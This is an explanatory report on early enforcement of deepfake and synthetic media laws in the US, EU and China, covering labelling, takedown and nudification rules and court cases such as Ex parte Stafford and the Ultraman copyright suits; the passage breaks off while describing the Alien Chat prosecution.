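# Early enforcement of synthetic media laws and what it shows about regulating AI outputs

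## What synthetic media laws require, and of whom

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text that an AI system has generated or altered. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media showing a real person doing or saying something they did not. Lawmakers began to write rules for deepfakes in 2019, when Virginia added fakes to its ban on sharing intimate images without consent, and Texas made it a crime to create and publish a deepfake video meant to sway an election. China's first labelling rule, for audio and video, took effect in January 2020. Almost every US state now has some criminal rule on deepfakes (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*), and Congress and the EU have added laws of their own.

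These laws differ most in whom they bind. The early American ones bind the person who publishes the fake. Later ones bind the platform that hosts it, and the newest reach the company whose system made it. What they demand mostly comes down to five duties:

- Do not publish. A person must not share a certain sort of fake, usually a sexual image of someone who did not consent or a deceptive video of a candidate close to an election.
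- Label. Someone must mark content as AI-made, either with an explicit label that people can see or hear, or with an implicit label that only software reads, such as file metadata or an invisible watermark.
- Remove on request. A platform must take an image down after the person in it asks.
- Do not offer the tool. A company must not supply a service that makes the forbidden sort of fake, whatever its users go on to do with the output.
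- Register with the state. A company must file details of its service with a regulator. Of the laws in the table below, only China's impose this.

### One fake image, from model to viewer

Suppose a man copies a colleague's photograph from her social media page and uploads it to a nudification app, which turns photos of clothed people into nudes. The app runs on an image model that another company trained. He posts the result on a large social network, where her friends see it. Whether the man, the app's operator, the model's developer or the social network has broken a rule depends heavily on where they are.

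The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of an AI system to put a machine-readable mark on what the system generates. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Chinese law also mostly says "provider", though "developer" is a plainer word for the company that builds or operates the system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the labelling article covers systems and does not explicitly cover general-purpose models. A company that only supplies the model is therefore encouraged, but not required, to build in marking, and the duty falls on the company that makes the app. The duty also applies to systems released under an open-source licence.

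The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also apply to companies that supply the underlying technology. These companies must assess the security of tools that edit faces or voices, prompt users to get consent from the person whose face they are editing, and file with the authorities. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must also file.

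Some laws apply to the app that produces the images. The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting a user nudify a picture of an identifiable person. It exempts tools that demand real technical skill from the user, so it doesn't cover ordinary photo-editing software. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans systems built for nudification, and also general systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company can therefore break the EU ban without intending its system to produce these images. In China, the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) also require app stores to ask whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, to check its labelling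 materials.

Synthetic media laws also apply to people who post images. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", its term for a realistic computer-made intimate image of an identifiable person. China requires people to declare that an image is AI-made when they upload it.

The EU's AI Act regulates the "deployer", whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use. The European Commission's examples of excluded use include private individuals who spread their deepfakes on social media, though other EU and national law may still apply to them. The Commission's earlier draft was stricter. Conventus Law reported in May 2026 that, under the draft, someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to attack the mayor's policies could not rely on the exception. Under the final text,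 a person who makes deepfakes for regular income is a deployer and must label them visibly.

In the US, the platform's duty starts when the colleague, or someone she authorises, sends a signed written request that locates the image, states in good faith that she did not consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The duty covers public services that mainly host what users post, but not email or broadband providers. Chinese platforms must check files for implicit labels without waiting for a complaint, and add a visible notice if they find one or otherwise suspect that the content is AI-generated. The AI Act requires much less of platforms. One that merely hosts the image is not a deployer, and the Commission only "strongly encouraged" such companies to preserve labels that others have attached.

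Her friends, the viewers, owe nothing. Labels exist for their benefit, and according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer cannot rely on the machine-readable mark alone, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools. Yet in this example nobody owes them a visible label under the AI Act. The Act does not cover the man, the app company owes only the machine-readable mark, and the platform is only a host. This seems a large gap, given how many deepfakes reach people this way. In China, the user and the platform both owe the visible label, and normally the app company does too.

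### Who enforces the duties, and what they must prove

Prosecutors have the hardest task. They must first identify the person responsible, then prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. For a sexual deepfake of an adult, federal law requires them to show that the defendant published it knowingly and without consent, that it was not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused harm.

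Regulators usually don't have to prove malice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the 48-hour rule and must show that a platform failed to "reasonably comply". To win a civil penalty, it must also show that the company knew its conduct was illegal, or that the circumstances implied it knew. Minnesota's attorney general must prove that a service let someone make a nude realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The statute's wording does not require proof that the operator meant harm, and the penalty can reach $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

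In the EU, national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement of the labelling rules. A missing mark is fairly easy to demonstrate. It is harder to show that a company's safeguards against nudification were not "reasonable and adequate", because that involves arguing about the state of the art, and the company will know far more about its system than the authority does. The Commission's AI Office takes over when one corporate group supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or when the system is part of a very large platform.

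Private plaintiffs need only show that their claims are more likely true than not, but they can sue only where a law allows it. Minnesota lets the person in the picture recover up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The Take It Down Act does not let her sue. If a platform ignores her request to remove the picture, she can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to act.

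### The First Amendment and Section 230

The First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, is one of two bodies of American law that determine how many of these requirements survive in court. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which in practice means that no less restrictive measure would work. Most laws fail this test. A deepfake does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and a majority of the justices declined to treat falsehood alone as unprotected. Defamation, fraud and obscenity are older exceptions to First Amendment protection. Compulsory labels raise a related problem because they require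 speakers to add to what they say.

Someone who risks punishment under a synthetic media law can sue to strike it down before anyone is punished. In this kind of suit, called a pre-enforcement challenge, they can also ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks the law while the case is pending.

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. It does not stop federal criminal prosecutions, but it overrides conflicting state laws. So if the colleague sued the social network under state law over the man's post, the network would have a strong defence. A service remains responsible, however, for information it developed itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains.

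Generative AI makes it hard to separate a company's content from its users' content, because the user types the request and the company's model produces the picture. Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and Lawfare identifies that phrase as the difficulty for a platform that runs its own chatbot. In March 2026 a court refused Meta the Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of an advertisement, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), though the plaintiffs later lost on other grounds.

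### European statutes and Chinese administrative power

The EU regulates synthetic media through two statutes. One of them, the AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and imposes transparency duties on systems that talk to people or generate content. The transparency duties include rules on synthetic media, and since 2 December 2026 the bans do too. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the transparency rules, and €35 million or 7% for breaking a ban (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

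The Digital Services Act governs platforms, whether or not AI made the content. Hosts must let people report illegal material, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about it and leave it up. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create and submit to independent audits, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The requirement to reduce risks does not fit neatly into any of the five duties, because the platform chooses how to meet it. It might label deepfakes, remove more of them or switch off a feature, and the Commission then judges whether that was enough.

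China relies on administrative power. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, can inspect a service, have it suspend new registrations or updates, and make it fix any problems inspectors find, all without a judge's approval. Companies cannot challenge the rules in court before they are enforced, as they can in the United States. The 2022 provisions and the 2025 measures set no fines of their own and refer regulators to the penalties in other laws. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Zilan Qian, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which the CAC pursues developers, app stores and platforms, while the police pursue users who spread fake news. It is unclear how the two pass cases to each other.

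### What counts as enforceable

In this report, a duty is enforceable if it has produced a penalty, a binding order or a documented change in conduct. A provision is dormant if it is in force but nobody has reported a penalty, order or prosecution under it. A rule can be both, as when companies start labelling their output because of a law that no regulator has yet used.

A search that finds no reported cases under a law does not, on its own, show why there are none. The law may be deterring people, in which case there should be traces, such as sites that close or block visitors from the state in question. The enforcers may lack staff, or anyone able to trace an anonymous account, and complaints may be piling up unanswered. There may be cases that nobody reported, since a guilty plea in a county court can easily escape the press and the legal databases, juvenile cases are often sealed, and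 Chinese regulators choose which penalties to publicise. Or the rule may be unusable, because some element is too hard to prove or an older law on harassment gets the same result with less effort. If prosecutors keep charging the same conduct under other statutes, that is a good sign of this last problem.

A single penalty is also weak evidence of wider compliance. Qian argues that compliance is a spectrum and that Chinese regulators mostly try to keep violations within a tolerable range. A fine against one small operator would make a duty enforceable in the sense above, even if most of the market carried on as before. The age of a rule also matters, and several of the most ambitious rules are only months or days old.

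| In effect from | Law | Main duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2019 | Virginia law on intimate images; Texas law on election deepfakes | Do not publish | People who share or publish the fake |
| January 2020 | China's audio-video provisions | Label | Services and users |
| January 2023 | China's Deep Synthesis Provisions | Label; register | Developers |
| August 2023 | EU Digital Services Act, for the first very large platforms | Assess and reduce risks | Platforms |
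| September 2024 | California's AB 2839 on election deepfakes | Do not publish | People who distribute the fake |
| May 2025 | US Take It Down Act, criminal part | Do not publish | People who publish the fake |
| September 2025 | China's Labelling Measures | Label | Developers, platforms and users |
| May 2026 | US Take It Down Act, removal part | Remove on request | Platforms |
| 1 August 2026 | Minnesota's nudification law | Do not offer the tool | Whoever runs the service |
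| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Article 50 (systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking) | Label | Developers and deployers |
| August 2026 | California's AI Transparency Act | Label | Large developers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act, nudification ban | Do not offer the tool | Developers, and deployers who use a system for this purpose |

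## 2019 to 2022: the first laws and how little they were used

Elections were one of two separate worries behind the American laws of 2019. State senator Bryan Hughes, who sponsored the Texas bill, argued that anyone could now get the tools to fake a video, and that people would find it increasingly hard to trust anything in public debate. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), he also conceded that the state probably couldn't ban the technology outright, so he targeted what he saw as its greatest threat. In a press release, the California Assembly Democratic Caucus (2019) warned of misinformation campaigns and complained that the federal government was doing nothing.

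The other worry was pornography. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, sponsored a California bill on sexual deepfakes because fakes of celebrities were multiplying. Making one in 2019 still took a good deal of technical skill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621* (2025).

Three states passed four laws between them:

| | Virginia HB 2678 | Texas SB 751 | California AB 730 | California AB 602 |
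|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sharing or selling a nude image of a recognisable person | Creating a deceptive video and having it published | Distributing deceptive images, audio or video of a candidate | Disclosing a sexual deepfake |
| State of mind | Malice, plus intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Intent to deceive, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Actual malice, plus intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter | Makers: should have known she did not consent. Others: actually knew |
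| Time window | None | 30 days from an election | 60 days from an election | None, but she must sue within three years of discovery |
| Remedy | Up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine | The candidate can sue for damages or a court order | The victim can sue for damages or a court order |
| Exemptions | Online services, for what others post | None | Satire, labelled fakes, paid broadcasts, news that flags the doubts | Public concern, newsworthy works, crime reports, court proceedings |

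### Sexual deepfakes in Virginia and California

Virginia changed its law the least. It already punished people who maliciously shared nude pictures of others, and the Virginia General Assembly's *HB2678* (2019) extended this protection to anyone recognisable in a fake made from their picture. Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under this section. The intent requirement fits a man who sends a fake to his ex-girlfriend's employer much better than it fits a stranger who posts the same fake on a forum for other strangers and never expects her to see it.

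It is unclear how often Virginia's prosecutors have used the new wording. Real and fake pictures fall under the same section, so even a full count of convictions would not show how many involved deepfakes. Victims can also sue under the Code of Virginia's *Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another*, whether or not prosecutors have charged anyone.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 602* (2019) lets a victim sue the maker who disclosed a fake if he should have known that she did not consent. She doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hurt her. A disclaimer saying that the video is fake is no defence, which makes sense, since this kind of harm doesn't depend on fooling anybody. Instead of proving her losses, she can ask for an award within a set range, which in the 2019 text was $1,500 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

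AB 602 was eventually used in August 2024, when San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, cited it in a suit against 16 nudification websites. At the time the law did not expressly let public prosecutors sue, so he relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them act against businesses that break other laws. Chiu then sponsored the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) to give prosecutors express power to sue, and the governor approved it in October 2025. The committee that examined the bill noted that nobody appeared to have challenged AB 602 in court on constitutional grounds. Victims may also have brought private suits that attracted no attention, since they have good reason to avoid publicity.

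### Election deepfakes in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 730* (2019) temporarily replaced an older rule against campaign photographs that had someone's image pasted in. Under the older rule, any registered voter could ask a court to block the material. AB 730 reserved that right for the candidate shown in the fake, though it required courts to hear such cases quickly.

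The candidate must show that the fake would look authentic to a reasonable person and would leave that person with a "fundamentally different" understanding from the one the original would give. The candidate must also show actual malice, which generally means that the distributor knew the material was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. They must prove all this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil plaintiffs normally have to meet. Platforms keep their Section 230 protection.

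A distributor can avoid liability by adding a label that meets the statute's requirements. In a video, the label's text must be at least as large as any other text and stay on screen throughout. In an audio recording, a clear voice must read the disclosure at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings.

Legislators wrote AB 730 to expire in January 2023. They amended it in September 2022 through the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 972* (2022). By 2024, when California passed further election deepfake laws, the expiry date had moved to January 2027. It is unclear whether any candidate has sued under AB 730.

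### Texas and two fakes that did not fit

The Texas bill passed the Senate 31–0 and the House 141–3. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019), is only a few lines long, has no exemption for satire or news, and doesn't mention AI. The Texas House Elections Committee's *Bill Analysis* records that the committee removed a requirement that AI be used, so someone using ordinary editing software can commit the offence.

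The law is narrow in other ways. It covers video, but not still pictures or audio alone, and an offender must both create the video and cause its publication. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for state and local officials, reported that a Texan who passed on a video made elsewhere would be liable, but that seems to be a mistake.

The first attempt to use SB 751 came within weeks, in October 2019, when Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, asked the district attorney to investigate his challenger, Tony Buzbee, over a television and online attack ad about a city intern on a $95,000 salary. According to FOX 26 Houston's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee’s attack ad*, Turner's campaign said the ad contained an invented text message between the two men and a photo of the mayor doctored to widen his nose. Buzbee replied that the graphic only illustrated a real text, and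 refused to withdraw the ad.

Turner's campaign hired a forensic firm to examine the ad, but the firm's chief executive, a former prosecutor, said he knew of no law that Buzbee had broken, according to KPRC 2's *Mayor Turner calls for criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee* (2019). His view is understandable, because neither a drawing of a text message nor a widened nose is obviously a video of a real person doing something. Two general web searches found no charge over the ad and no other reported attempt to use SB 751.

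A much clearer deception fell outside the law in April 2024. A political action committee, Club for Growth Action, sent voters a mailer with fake pictures of Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House. One side showed him in an intimate hug with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and the other showed him speaking at a Democratic news conference. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the mailer used still pictures and went out just before the law's 30-day window opened. "It's not against the law here," the political lawyer Andrew Cates told a House committee. The committee's chairman replied that a video is only a lot of images played quickly, but he accepted that the law might need updating.

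The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* would have removed the 30-day limit, but the television station KEYT reported in March 2026 that the limit still applied. The statute therefore did not cover a deepfake ad attacking the Democrat James Talarico that month, because the next elections, a runoff in late May and the general election in November, were more than 30 days away. A separate bill to require disclosure of AI in political ads passed the Texas House in 2025 and stalled in the Senate.

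### *Ex parte Stafford*

SB 751 also has a legal problem. Legislators put it in section 255.004 of the Election Code, next to an older clause that made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message. Prosecutors charged John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist, under the older clause for text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. He challenged the clause before trial, and on 4 September 2024 the Court of Criminal Appeals, the highest Texas court for criminal cases, ruled that it violated the First Amendment.

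In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, Judge Jesse McClure (2024), writing for the majority, applied strict scrutiny and objected to four parts of the older clause. One was the requirement of "intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", which SB 751 repeats word for word. He reasoned that influencing elections is the essence of political speech, so this requirement excludes hardly anything.

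The opinion never mentions the deepfake clause, which remains in force. But it weakens the clause, which now relies mostly on the words "intent to deceive" to limit its scope. In May, the National Law Review's *TEXAS DID IT FIRST* (2024) had argued that those words would limit it enough, since they leave parody and satire alone. That argument is still respectable after the ruling, because McClure's main complaint was that the older clause punished true statements, whereas SB 751 applies only to videos of things that did not happen. He also accepted that answering a lie with the truth might not always work as an alternative to punishment.

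But he faulted the older clause for not requiring that the misrepresentation be material, and SB 751 doesn't require that either. As worded, it could make a fake video of a mayor shaking someone's hand a crime, if the video was made to deceive voters. McClure also observed that the First Amendment protects even false statements that damage public figures. Texas's best argument is probably the one Judge Kevin Yeary made in his dissent in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024). He wrote that deceiving voters about who sent a message is arguably fraud, which the Constitution does not protect. A prosecutor could try to extend that argument to deepfakes, but no other judge joined the dissent.

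*Stafford* therefore makes SB 751 riskier to use, since the first defendant would surely copy Stafford's challenge. But it can't explain why prosecutors didn't use the law before 2023, when a lower court first ruled for Stafford. Doubts about whether the law complied with the First Amendment might explain this, since people raised them from the start. TribTalk published *Texas deepfake law unlikely to survive scrutiny of the courts* (2019) less than two weeks after the law took effect.

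### Why so few cases?

Perhaps there was little to prosecute. This is plausible for elections before generative AI became cheap. Even in 2024, the Stanford law professor Nate Persily told the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies that deepfakes rarely have much effect on what an average user believes, because they make up so little of what people see. That explanation is much less plausible for sexual deepfakes, which were already common enough in 2019 for the actors' union to want a law.

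A scarcity of fakes may not fully explain the lack of prosecutions in Texas. By the 2026 primaries, candidates were freely using AI to mock each other, and The Texas Tribune (2026) called the situation a "free-for-all", but the web searches found no charges from that year. The evidence is limited because some of the ads were open parody and some concerned a US Senate seat. FOX 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* reports that the Texas law covers only state races, although the text of SB 751 contains no such limit.

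The intent requirements, as written, are an obstacle to prosecution, particularly in Virginia, where prosecutors must prove both malice and a purpose such as harassment. Texas requires intent to influence the election result, which is easy to prove for an attack ad, and intent to deceive, which is harder. Buzbee's reply shows how a defendant would contest the claim of intent to deceive. But prosecutors would have reached that question only if the ad had counted as a deepfake video.

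Experts predicted that anonymity would make these laws hard to enforce. Route Fifty warned in 2019 that tracing a viral video to its source could take a lot of time and money and still fail. But the sources of the Houston ad and the Phelan mailer were known. Candidates and political committees usually want voters to see their ads, and have to buy airtime or postage. Anonymity probably matters more for sexual deepfakes. The California committee found that nudification sites often belong to fictitious entities beyond the reach of the state's laws.

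The new laws may have been little used partly because older laws already covered some cases. California's news publishers opposed AB 730 partly because victims could already sue for defamation, and Virginia's statute expressly allows prosecutors to use other charges. But neither Texas incident is an example of someone choosing an older law to deal with a deepfake.

The simplest explanation for why the Texas law was little used is that it did not cover the fakes people made. The Houston ad's content fell outside the law, the Phelan mailer was in the wrong medium and came too early, and the Talarico ad also came too early. These are only three incidents, but in none of them was the problem identifying who was responsible. Some of this may have been deliberate. Matthew Ferraro, a lawyer who specialised in deepfakes, told Route Fifty in 2019 that legislators were probably trying to make a statement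 that the behaviour was wrong, and he doubted many prosecutions would follow.

### China's "prominent" labels

China's regulators took almost the opposite approach, with rules that applied all year round and to any subject. Three agencies, including the CAC, issued these rules on online audio and video in 2019. Article 11 required a "prominent" label on inauthentic recordings made or spread using deep learning or virtual reality, and the rules also banned using these technologies for fake news.

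China's rules made a prominent label compulsory but, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, did not include a technical standard for what counted as prominent. Companies had to guess what the label should look like. California had specified the size and duration of its label in detail, but the label was only a way for distributors to avoid liability.

This vagueness probably mattered less than it would have in Texas. A prosecutor there has to persuade a court that the statute covers a particular video, while a Chinese regulator can tell a company that its label is too small. It is unclear how often regulators did so under Article 11. Rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 extended the duty to platforms, which had to add a prominent label to any synthetic content they found without one before distributing it further. The Deep Synthesis Provisions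 followed in January 2023 and also covered text and still images.

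## 2023 to 2025: China's deep synthesis rules in practice

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese government's name for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to generate or edit text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, apply to nearly any online service that does this. They bind the service providers, the "technical supporters" who supply the underlying tools, the app stores that distribute the services and the people who use them.

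Users have the fewest duties. They must not make or spread fake news, or anything else that Chinese law already prohibits, and nobody may delete or hide a label that a service has attached. Providers have most of the duties. The Chinese central government requires them to review user inputs and system outputs, keep logs, report illegal material, and warn, restrict or ban the users responsible.

### Identity checks, consent and filing

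Providers must verify users' identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card, before letting them publish through the service. This deals with the anonymity that worried American commentators in 2019, at least when the maker of a fake uses a Chinese service.

The consent rule for face and voice editing only requires a service to prompt its users to get consent. The article does not require the service to check that they did.

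The filing procedure comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, according to the translation in CYRILLA, a database of internet law. A company that has filed must show its filing number on its website or app. App stores must check that a service has filed and completed its security assessment, and must refuse, suspend or remove services that break the rules. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* describes filing as required before any public-facing AI service can launch, which makes it close to a licence.

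### Two tiers of label

Article 16 requires an implicit label, in any form that doesn't interfere with use, on everything users generate or edit with a service. Article 17 also requires an explicit label, but only where the output might confuse or mislead the public. It applies this rule to chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, face generation and face swaps, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. Services outside these categories only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

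Companies therefore had to judge for themselves whether a picture might mislead people. Neither kind of label had a common technical format until the labelling measures of 2025.

### What the Interim Measures changed

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They added little on labels, since Article 12 refers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Their larger changes concerned responsibility for what a model produces.

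HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* quotes the main articles of the Interim Measures. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service, including through a programming interface. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The Deep Synthesis Provisions already required providers to deal with illegal content and discipline the users behind it. The Interim Measures also treat such content as a fault in the model, which the provider must fix.

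### The Gansu train crash

The best-known early police case involved a fake article about a train crash in Gansu province that had supposedly killed nine people. Several accounts on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu, posted it in April 2023, and it drew more than 15,000 views before its removal. Police traced it to a man surnamed Hong. According to The Star's *China arrests ChatGPT user who faked deadly train crash story* (2023), he had used ChatGPT to rework viral news stories, and told investigators that friends had shown him how to earn money from clicks.

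Police announced the case in May. South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT* called it the first known detention in China over the use of an AI chatbot. Police had searched Hong's home and then taken "criminal coercive measures", which Fortune (2023) explained as temporary restrictions on a suspect's freedom. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023) reported that the arrest came during a three-month campaign against vulgar and fake content. These reports cover the detention but not any later trial.

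The suspected offence was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order crime that is much older than the rules on AI. Hong's article also seems to be exactly the kind of fake news that the Deep Synthesis Provisions ban users from making. The provisions rely on public-order and criminal law for their penalties, so the use of an older offence is much weaker evidence that the rule is unusable than it would be in the United States.

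The duties on companies had very little effect in this case because ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, where people reach it through software that bypasses internet controls. So no Chinese AI provider checked Hong's identity, reviewed the article or labeled it. Article 17 binds only providers, so Hong had no duty under it to label the article himself.

### Two Ultraman cases

Civil courts got further with the companies, in two copyright suits about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The same Shanghai licensing company brought both.

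The defendant in the first case ran an image-generating website that the Guangzhou Internet Court calls "Tab", using a model it had bought access to rather than trained itself. When users typed "Ultraman", the site generated images of the character. On 8 February 2024 the court ruled that the operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. The scholars who translated the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) judgment consider it possibly the first anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

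Tab's operator argued that the Interim Measures didn't apply to it, because the model belonged to another company. The court disagreed, since the definition of a provider covers services built on someone else's interface. Damages then depended on whether the operator was at fault, and here the court turned to the regulations. KWM's *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* sets out three failures:

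- Tab had no channel through which copyright owners could complain, as Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires.
- It didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights.
- It didn't label its pictures as AI-generated, as Article 12 of the Measures and Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions require.

The court's use of the labelling duty is surprising, because a copy of Ultraman infringes copyright whether or not it has a label, and Article 17 is meant to stop the public being misled. The court reasoned that labels also protect copyright owners, who can see that a picture came from an AI system and act accordingly. As a result, a company in a commercial dispute could invoke a duty owed to viewers.

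The court awarded the licensee 10,000 yuan (about €1,270) of the 300,000 it had asked for. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* lists several circumstances the court considered, including that only paying members could get the images and that the operator had tried to block them after it was sued. The judges also thought it unwise to overburden providers while the industry was young.

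The order to stop was probably a greater burden than the damages. Tab had blocked the word "Ultraman", but users could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of him. A keyword filter can't do what the court wanted, which was to let people use Ultraman-related prompts normally without getting pictures substantially similar to the originals. But the court refused to order Tab's operator to delete training data, because the operator had none.

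The second defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform where users could train and share LoRA models. A LoRA is a small add-on, often trained on a small number of pictures, that adapts a large image model to a particular subject or style. Users had made Ultraman LoRAs that other users could apply to generate the character reliably.

The Hangzhou Internet Court found the company liable in September 2024 for contributing to its users' infringement. It ordered the company to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs and pay 30,000 yuan. The company had claimed a safe harbour, which protects online services from liability for users' material if they respond properly to complaints. But Hogan Lovells, a law firm, reports that the court gave weight to how obvious the infringement was, noting that the platform had promoted Ultraman models on its homepage, earned money from memberships,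 and told users that it wouldn't review their uploads. LoRAs also made the output predictable, so the company could foresee infringement more easily than the operator of an ordinary image generator could.

After the suit began, the company blocked some of the material and started checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as evidence that the company could have done so earlier. On appeal, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court took the same measures as a sign that the company hadn't intended to compete unfairly, and upheld the judgment in December 2024. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* adds that the courts favoured a lenient standard for training and a stricter one for outputs and their use.

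### How the standard of care developed

In a third case, a platform avoided liability by taking precautions that Tab hadn't. In November 2025 a court in Shanghai's Jinshan district considered a LoRA that reproduced Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series. The court held the user who trained and published the model directly liable, but not the platform (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). The platform had a complaint mechanism and intellectual property clauses in its user agreement, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), and there was no evidence that it was at fault.

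This could become a checklist, since a complaint form and a paragraph in the terms of service are easy to add and neither stops a model from reproducing Medusa. But Shuimu had also pointed to intellectual property clauses and a takedown procedure, and it lost, probably because it had promoted the infringing models on its homepage.

Courts have applied similar reasoning outside copyright. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by a user whose chatbot had given him the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" him 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang, in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, describes the emerging test as fault-based and consistent with the Interim Measures. Another court ordered two companies to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over an AI service designed to produce posts for that platform. According to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated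 'social recommendation post' case* (2026), the companies had failed to take reasonable care in how the tool worked and what it was for.

In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court reduced providers' exposure to liability in its first rules on AI disputes. The rules draw on the safe harbour, so a generative AI provider can avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after a complaint. Yicai's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reported a court official's argument that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result. Tab's operator, which acted as soon as it received the court papers, might have had a better defence under these rules. But its filter still let "Tiga" through, and stopping a model from making another infringing picture is much harder than deleting one.

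### The voice actor's case

On 23 April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided what Chinese commentators call the country's first case on AI-generated voices. The plaintiff, a voice actor surnamed Yin, sued five companies after finding a synthetic version of her voice on sale. A media company had recorded her and passed on the audio, which a software developer turned into a product.

The court held that a synthetic voice can infringe a person's rights if the public, or part of it, can recognise that person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. The case summary from WIPO (2025), the UN's intellectual property agency, records that the media company and the developer had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan between them. A third company had bought the voice product at a reasonable price, believing it was authorised. It had to apologise but owed no damages. Nobody appealed, according to CIPLawyer's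 *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024), so the ruling is final.

Yin's complaint concerned the problem that the consent rule in the Deep Synthesis Provisions addresses, but the judge relied on the Civil Code, as China Daily's *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* reported. That makes sense because the Civil Code gives a person rights over her voice, whereas the provisions only require a service to remind its users to ask for her consent. Yin won 25 times as much as the Ultraman licensee did in Guangzhou.

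### Alien Chat

Criminal courts went furthest in holding developers responsible. In May 2023, two developers began building Alien Chat, an AI companion app, on top of a foreign language model. They hadn't done a security assessment or filed with the regulator. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), a report in the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报), records that the app still went onto an app platform that June and attracted about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid. The developers took in more than 3.6 million yuan. App stores already had a duty to check filings, but that check evidently failed. Police arrested the two in April 2024 after users reported the app.

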